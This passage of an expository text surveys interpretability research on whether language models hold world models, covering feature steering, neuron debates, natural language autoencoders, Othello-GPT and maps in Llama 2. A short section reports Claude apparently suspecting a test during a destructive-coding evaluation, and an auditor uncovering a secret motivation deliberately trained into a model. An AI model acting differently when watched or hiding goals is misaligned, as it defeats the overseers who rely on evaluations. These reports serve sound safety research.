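The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed value while the model ran. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it had none. With the feature fixed at this value, it wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described itself as the structure across the bay.

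The direction affects the output and can even override the model's usual description of itself. But ordinary text never activates the feature that strongly, so its responses to ordinary text and images are better evidence of what it represents.

These results count against the idea that a model only matches words on the surface. The English and Japanese names share no characters, and a photograph contains no words. A list of the bridge's names in every language would explain the response to both names but not the response to the photograph.

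The feature could still have come from statistics about word sequences. Web pages often give a name in two languages or print a caption under a photograph, and a network can learn from these that the different forms belong together. Claude 3 Sonnet also learned from images, so it doesn't test what text alone can teach, which was the subject of Bender and Koller's octopus argument. Whether such a feature is a concept in the philosophical sense is a separate question.

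### One feature for several languages

A feature that responds to several languages might not affect the model's answers in those languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this by using attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. All three graphs contained shared features for smallness and for opposites, along with features specific to the prompt's language.

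The researchers then changed one part at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with ones for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with ones for heat, it gave the word for "cold". Changing the language features produced the right answer in another language. If the model only had separate phrase lists for English, French and Chinese, researchers could not exchange parts like this.

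Languages share the most features in the middle layers. Features near the input and output are more specific to each language, as expected for a network that has to read and write different words. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. However, the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words, while other languages relied more on features that marked the language.

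### Features that are not single directions

Some properties don't fit on a line. If a model placed the days of the week along one direction, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. A circle keeps them adjacent, with each day about 51 degrees from the next, but it takes two dimensions.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles for days and months in several language models. To test whether the models used the circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation to a different point on the circle, and the answer tended to change to match. The result contradicts the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has just one direction, but is consistent with the weaker version, in which a feature can span a few directions.

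Other representations follow a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. As a line gets longer, the activation moves along a curved path through several dimensions. A sparse autoencoder cuts this path into pieces and assigns each piece a feature, such as one for lines of roughly 40 characters. The resulting list of features looks like a set of separate concepts, although the model represents a continuous quantity. Other quantities, such as dates and the positions of places, may lie closer to straight lines.

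### What sparse autoencoders miss

An autoencoder's features can also leave out much of what the model uses. One way to measure how much is missing is to replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This is a rough extrapolation about the autoencoders of 2024. A small rise in error can equal such a large drop in computing power because, late in training, each further improvement takes much more computation.

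In the Golden Gate Bridge study, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder.

More fundamentally, the method can find patterns in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper collects similar cases from interpretability research, where sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. A random network can still produce different activations for different words, so an autoencoder trained on it may well yield a feature that responds to one topic. A sensible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that training created the feature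 or that the model uses it.

Researchers also disagree about how useful the features are. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of steering models and found that asking for a topic in the prompt worked better than any method that changed activations. It also found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive with several simpler methods. A later paper disputes this in its title, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who advised two of the *AxBench* researchers, replied with a song in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026).

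None of these results shows that directions are the wrong idea. The interventions on Claude would be hard to explain if its directions carried no information.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons, the individual units inside MLP layers, seemed too tangled to study. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. He had helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition.

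In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread across a group of dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026).

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training images the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Neurons were also easy to interpret in versions of very different sizes. Those in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated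 things into the same neurons.

The essay gives preliminary figures for language models. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

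Better tools and newer models explain some of this difference, but much depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron might call the letters and the phrase unrelated, while someone who saw it develop might call them one job. The essay acknowledges that its percentages depend on such choices. The example is also evidence against surface word-matching, because the link from "diy" to "do it yourself" depends on what the abbreviation stands for.

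The essay divided researchers. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Potts told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

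Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right. A label describes when a neuron is active, but researchers could label every neuron and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Potts's objection was stronger in October than it is now, because Goodfire published experiments three weeks later.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Its MLP layers consist of experts, and when the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts chosen at each step, the model's error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then described what each tested neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description of a neuron for Colorado would rule out most random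 passages. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could follow that many by hand, even if every neuron had a clear label. The study doesn't test whether the labels are right, so it bears more on Hilton's complaint than on Cammarata's 90%.

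A neuron can also seem to represent more unrelated concepts than it does if researchers examine only what activates it. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what those vectors contribute. One neuron in a Llama model is active on questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

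That neuron is interpretable, but it seems to represent a name rather than a person or a program. It is in one of the later layers, where the model selects a word to write. A model can therefore have features in its middle layers that represent things and units near its output that represent words, so anyone making an argument about surface word-matching has to specify which part of the network they mean.

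Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Superposition may also occur in the residual stream but not in neurons, as Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. On this view, the residual stream has to carry information for every later layer, so it has more need to compress, while superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's findings about neurons do little to undermine the account of overlapping directions in the residual stream, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature was found.

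### Describing activations in sentences

Another method produces neither a list of features nor labels for neurons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. They train the first to turn an activation into a short text and the second to turn that text back into an activation. The score for the pair is

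1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The versions in the paper score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the texts fail to capture 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

The score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't read. To keep the text in ordinary language, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of passages, then penalise the first copy for drifting too far from its starting point.

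The researchers tested the texts by editing them. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the text for one activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. At a high enough strength, the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house", but this steering worked only about half the time.

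The method has also led to a finding that researchers could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, before the reply began, the texts repeatedly referred to Russian as the user's supposed first language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

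The texts often contain invented details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. These details usually fit the general theme, and researchers can catch them by comparing the text with the prompt, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of destructive behaviour during coding, the texts suggested 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote this, compared with less than 1% of the time in real conversations. That difference suggests the method detects something real about test prompts, but it can't confirm any single description.

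Anthropic presents the texts describing Claude's activations as Claude's "thoughts". The network that writes them is itself a language model trained on human writing, so it may mention suspicions and plans because people write about behaviour that way. The mind-like wording is therefore weak evidence for the metaphor of a mind.

The texts can still help someone find a hidden problem. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motivation and had an automated auditor look for it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so running the method on every token of a long conversation would take too much compute.

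## The board inside a game-playing network

A direction for a bridge or for French represents one property of a text. The world-model metaphor implies that a network keeps track of a whole situation and uses that information to choose the next token. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly with the board game Othello, because they know the true position after every move and can compare it with the network's representation of each square.

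### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that experiments can test. It starts from a world w, such as a game in progress. The network receives only an observation α(w), such as the list of moves. Its early layers, f₁, turn this into activations, and its later layers, f₂, turn the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g can read a simplified state of the world from them:

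g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here φ(w) is what someone would write down after looking at the world directly. In Othello, φ(w) is the contents of the 64 squares, and g is a probe. The equation means that reading the board from the activations gives the same result as looking at the board. Real networks make errors, so the equation only has to hold approximately.

Both g and φ have to be simple, and g is usually linear, so that the probe can't compute the board on its own.

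A representation can still fit this equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. A representation of which Othello squares are empty fails this test, because a square stays occupied once a player has put a disc there. Which player owns the disc is harder to compute from the input, because later moves can change the owner.

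The researchers call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the network's output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must represent that label somewhere, so finding it inside the network is unsurprising. In Othello, the output is a set of likely next moves, and many different boards allow the same moves, so the moves alone don't determine the board.

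A world model is "causal" if the output depends on it. In symbols,

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

where z stands for the activations and h picks out some aspect of the output, such as which moves get a high probability. The function φ₂ computes that aspect from the simplified state alone. One example is a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the review was positive, and fixing it at 0 or 1 made the network write negative or positive text. This neuron is a causal model of the reviewer's mood, but an incomplete one, because mood doesn't determine the next character.

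The definition is weaker than Craik's idea of a small-scale model for trying out actions, because it only requires the network to represent the current state. Accuracy is also not part of the definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of all possible move sequences, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

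Other researchers define a world model by behaviour. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network has recovered the rules of a game if it allows exactly the legal continuations from every position. The tic-tac-toe table would pass this test. The paper also shows that a nearly perfect score on next moves can be very weak evidence of a world model. In its version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the game.

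### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can change the owner of discs placed much earlier.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games in which both sides chose random legal moves. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, vectors of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. The training data contained only moves, such as "C5", with no board, colours or rules. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill had its own token. The tokens' vectors were random at the start, so they did not encode that C5 is next to D5.

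After training, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had not been trained on.

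This result rules out a lookup table of games, but not a set of shortcuts.

The researchers therefore trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks, had an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a network with random parameters, so training had made the board easier to read. Even so, a nonlinear probe may compute part of the board itself instead of reading it from the network.

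### Flipping one square

The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Suppose Black opens with C5, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. The move traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5, so D5 turns black. The middle of the board then looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | | | | |
| C | | | black | |
| D | | black | black | |
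| E | | white | black | |
| F | | | | |

White has one disc, on E4, and three legal replies. C4 would trap D4, C6 would trap D5, and E6 would trap E5.

Suppose researchers change the activations so that the probe reads D5 as white, without changing the list of moves. On the altered board, C6 is illegal because it no longer traps anything. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each would trap a black disc against D5. C4 and E6 remain legal. If the network uses the board that the probe reads, its predictions should change to match the altered board; otherwise, it should go on predicting C6.

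Black's first move always captures a disc, so no legal game leads to the altered board. The network therefore can't have memorised the right replies to it.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the network's top predictions and for each illegal move among them. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the altered reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. After the intervention, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

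Changing a single layer was not enough. In one example the researchers describe, the next layer restored the square to its original colour, so they repeated the change in later layers until the original colour stopped returning. Several layers apparently compute the board from the moves, so later layers can undo a change made to just one.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, and their failure had suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form.

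A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, a disc's colour is

colour = m × t

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Even if the activations contain m and t perfectly, no weighted sum of the two equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why it succeeded and the linear probe failed.

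With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6% in the best layer. Interventions also became simpler. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream in every layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors.

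Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits this coding. Representing discs this way would also let the network use the same rules for Black and White.

Some of the probes' success comes cheaply. The linear probe already reaches about 91% accuracy near the input, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that it works even on a version of Othello-GPT with a single layer. This bears on whether the board is "learned" or is already there in the list of moves. A high score alone can't settle that. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes measuring how much a probe adds to what simple features of the input already predict:

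(probe score − simple score) / (best possible score − simple score)

If simple features score 0.9 out of a possible 1, a probe that scores 0.99 closes 90% of the gap between them and a perfect score. If they score 0.98, the same probe closes only half of it. In Othello-GPT, the linear probe's error falls from about 9% near the input to 0.4% in the best layer, which suggests that the layers in between compute the state of most of the squares the probe misreads near the input.

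The 64 squares and three possible states give 192 separate directions, which looks like a plain list of facts about squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the list has structure. Their probe has one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a matrix B that it computes from the activations. The score for a given square and state is

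rᵀBf

This probe also reaches 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of the linear probe's 98,304. When the researchers compressed the linear probe to about the same size by a standard method, its accuracy fell to 85%.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. In about 60% of the closest matches between vectors, the two squares are neighbours on the board, and in most of the rest they share a row, column or diagonal. This pattern was much weaker when the researchers trained the same probe on artificial activations that encoded the same boards with random vectors. Othello-GPT's training data didn't specify which squares are neighbours, so the network must have learned some of this geometry from the games. Interventions with the new probe changed the predicted moves as expected, but Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself splits the board into squares and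 states.

### A board made of local rules

None of these results shows how the network gets from a list of moves to a board. A programmer would probably write one short procedure that replays the game, checks the lines around each new disc and flips the trapped discs. Researchers who looked for such a procedure in 2024 found many narrow rules instead, and described the network as a "bag of heuristics".

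*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of these rules. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer pushes the squares B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc placed on the edge often captures the discs next to it. But the rule doesn't check who owned those discs, and the player may have made the capture in another direction. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

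Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical condition is that one square is empty, the next one on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own, which makes a move to the first square legal.

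Replacing the well-explained neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, while removing the neurons reduced it sharply. The researchers also switched off only the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow such simple rules.

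The heuristics are compatible with a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it. Their definition requires that the activations contain the board and that the output depend on it, but not that f₁, the part that computes the board, be short or elegant. Many of the local rules write to the board representation or read from it, so they are part of how the network builds and uses its model. Some critics of world models still take the heuristics as evidence that the network has only a collection of tricks and no real model. But the rule for legal moves in Othello is itself a long list of local checks, one for each square and each line through it.

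The network's depth also makes a short procedure harder to learn. A game can last 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only 8 layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves. The network therefore has to work out many captures at once, from information that is still incomplete, and rough rules that correct one another are a plausible way to do that.

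The heuristics also limit how much of the network's behaviour the board can explain. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often arrives at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first reads the whole board correctly, so it can't be using the complete board for those predictions. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Yet flipping a square in the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses several circuits and that the board is only one route to the answer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this, and describe such a network as having a world model that explains only part of its behaviour.

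### Two sets of rules in one network

A model trained on the web has to handle many sets of rules, some of which conflict. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) reproduced this problem on a small scale by training networks of Othello-GPT's size on mixtures of two games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line, so a player who traps four discs flips two of them instead of all four, as in ordinary Othello. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards in the two games, and for a while nothing in the list shows which game it comes from.

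The network represented the board in much the same way for both kinds of game. Researchers could use a direction found in one kind to change the network's predicted moves in the other, and this worked nearly as well as using the other kind's own direction. The two representations differed mainly on squares that were likely to have different owners under the two sets of rules.

A small circuit in the middle layers handled the conflict. One MLP layer responded to squares where the two boards would differ, and a single attention head in the next layer passed on information about which game was more likely. Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit while the moves still fitted both games. They then took the total probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, and measured the share that went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. That share was 0.48 without steering,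 0.68 when they steered towards ordinary Othello, and 0.01 when they steered towards the variant.

Another variant deletes captured discs instead of turning them over. After about a dozen moves, a list of moves that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, and the network largely stopped representing the variant's board. It kept both possible boards only where both were useful for prediction. A probe for the variant's board was right on only about 67% of squares, compared with about 99% for ordinary Othello.

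Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a copy of the game that used a different token for each square than the original did. The directions for the two copies looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. A single rotation of each layer's directions raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The network had arranged both boards in the same pattern. Statistics about particular tokens can't easily explain this, since the two copies use the same tokens for different squares.

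### Where the model breaks down

Othello-GPT's top choice is almost always legal, but the network also gives some probability to illegal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability of illegal moves grew during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. A program that samples from these probabilities would therefore break the rules more often than one that always plays the top choice, which is illegal 0.01% of the time.

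The researchers sorted illegal moves into three types: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that capture nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three types, although the network had trained only on legal games. These results need the same caution as other probe results. For example, a move to an occupied square usually repeats an earlier token, which a network could detect without tracking who owns any disc.

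Cao and colleagues also looked for a signal that requires no labels. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next and compared this with the usual distance at that stage of a game. This score was higher for a random illegal move than for a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Using a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped heavily, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the network uses this signal.

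Training data also affects how consistent the network's model of the board is. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on about 110,000 championship games, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. Vafa and colleagues tested both versions with different move sequences that lead to the same board. The network trained on random games treated them alike, as it should. The championship version sometimes allowed a move after one sequence and rejected it after the other. It also produced mostly illegal games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games cover a narrow range of positions. But this version also trained on less than a hundredth as many games, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

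Even networks that predict well may not generalise mainly from the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined how models extrapolate from a small amount of new information. Othello models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, rather than by the full board. Two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones later, so a network that treats them alike will lose information it needs for later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this tendency to training, which most directly strengthens features that help predict the next token.

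Average scores on random games can hide such weaknesses. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a harder test for networks trained on chess, in which an adversary chooses legal moves to try to force the network into an illegal one.

### From Othello to language

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim that a network trained only to predict tokens can't represent the situation behind them. This doesn't show that large language models represent the situations they write about, because Othello is unusually favourable to a world model. The training text always follows the rules, every token is a move, and the list of moves determines the whole board. By contrast, a novel leaves most of its world undescribed, and posts on a web forum may contradict each other.

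The models also differ in size relative to their task. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters for one board game. Solar Open 2 has 10,000 times as many, but those parameters have to cover every subject in its training text. That could leave less room for thousands of special rules about any one domain and so favour more general methods. It could also leave the model with only rough heuristics for domains that seldom come up. The Othello experiments don't show which is more likely.

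In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to larger models. They trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and represented it in very similar ways. The earlier result is therefore unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of the small network. But because these models were trained on Othello moves for the experiment, it doesn't show what language models learn from ordinary text.

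Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers can hope to find, at most, a set of "local" world models in a general-purpose system, each of which works only for certain inputs. They cite an earlier experiment in which a language model read English descriptions of actions in a simple setting, and researchers could partly recover the resulting state from its activations. The experiment did not show that this representation played any role when the text was about something else. If Li and colleagues are right, finding that a language model tracks a chessboard would be little evidence that it tracks the characters in a story, and researchers would have to test each domain separately.

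## Maps, places and physical systems

Researchers have looked for maps inside models trained on ordinary text, even though that text mentions most places without giving their locations. They have also trained networks on taxi routes and planetary orbits, where, as in Othello, they know the true state at every token.

### Latitude, longitude and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, works and events through the Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of each name to predict a latitude and longitude or a date. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, on names not used to train the probes. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

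| Names | Number | Predicted quantity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Location | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Location | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Location | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

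Small nonlinear networks did little or no better than the linear probes, so places and dates seem to lie along directions in activation space. New York's low score is unsurprising because few texts mention its individual schools and housing projects.

A probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the model only had a yes-or-no feature for each country, the probe could learn from its training labels to answer with the coordinates of central France whenever the France feature was active. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict the locations of places there. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised the average from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the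 missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. The researchers call this weak evidence for a real map, since features for larger regions could have the same effect.

They also looked for signs that the model uses these directions. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they held a single neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed with the neuron's value. For places, they only switched neurons off. Without one of these neurons, the model became worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a statement that Mount Etna is one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model therefore uses some information about dates and regions. But the researchers didn't test the equivalent of flipping an Othello square, which would be to move a city to a new location inside the model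 and check whether the model's answers about distances or neighbours changed.

### Was the map already in the text?

Texts that mention Lyon often mention Paris too, and seldom mention Osaka. A simple linear method can turn counts of the words near each place name into a rough map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore argue that finding geography in a network's activations doesn't show that the network computed it. They name Gurnee and Tegmark's result as one that needs more work before anyone can call the map "learned" in their sense. The counting method also works for fictional places. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a study that found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

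Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. This shows that Llama 2's map is better, but not that it is different in kind, since counts from much more text might also give a better map. A fair comparison would use the same places and training text for both methods.

Another reply depends on what we treat as the network's data. When Llama 2 reads "Caspian Sea", its input is a few tokens, not a table of word counts. Nothing in those tokens gives a latitude, so training must have stored the information in the parameters. In that sense the model did learn the map, though perhaps by a process equivalent to counting. The objection also weakens the parrot metaphor, because if counts of neighbouring words contain a map, then a system built from word statistics can represent something about the places the words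 stand for.

*Spurious Sparks of AGI*, an online essay, is more sceptical and argues that such patterns are unsurprising. In its example, real coordinates from Gurnee and Tegmark's data are mixed with noise and many irrelevant numbers, then fed into a network with random parameters. A linear probe on this untrained network recovers a rough world map. A probe's success can therefore mean little when the input contains the answer, but Llama 2 received only names. The essay also points out that Llama 2's training text probably included coordinates, for instance from Wikipedia, so the model may have memorised them. Memorisation is hard to rule out for geography because a city's position is an arbitrary fact that any system would have to store. A model would provide better evidence of a map if it used stored positions to work out something it hadn't stored, such as the distance between two villages.

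### Above, below and behind

A model can't have memorised the position of an object that the prompt has just introduced. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of a spatial model, because the relation is stated in the sentence.

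The way the relations combine is more informative. If the model represents space, the sum of its vectors for "above" and "right" should point in about the same direction as its vector for "diagonally above and to the right". When the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the average angle between the sum and the actual diagonal vector was 6 degrees. In the full activations it was 67 degrees, where 90 would mean no similarity. The spatial pattern exists, but it is a small part of what these vectors contain.

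Tehenan and colleagues then added the vector for a relation to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. In 100 trials for each relation, the model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and 5 times for "behind". The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is several tokens long. That doesn't explain why steering worked far less often for "behind", which is a single word.

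A trial counted as a success if the answer contained the right word. The added vector may therefore have made the word "above" more likely without moving the cup in any internal scene. A stronger test would be to ask the model a question whose answer depends on the cup's new position, such as which object is highest.

### Two routes to the same corner

Researchers use probes to look for a map inside a network. Vafa and colleagues, who also tested Othello-GPT, instead checked whether a network's output is consistent with any map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some random variation, and a third on random walks. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of moves such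 as "N" or "SW".

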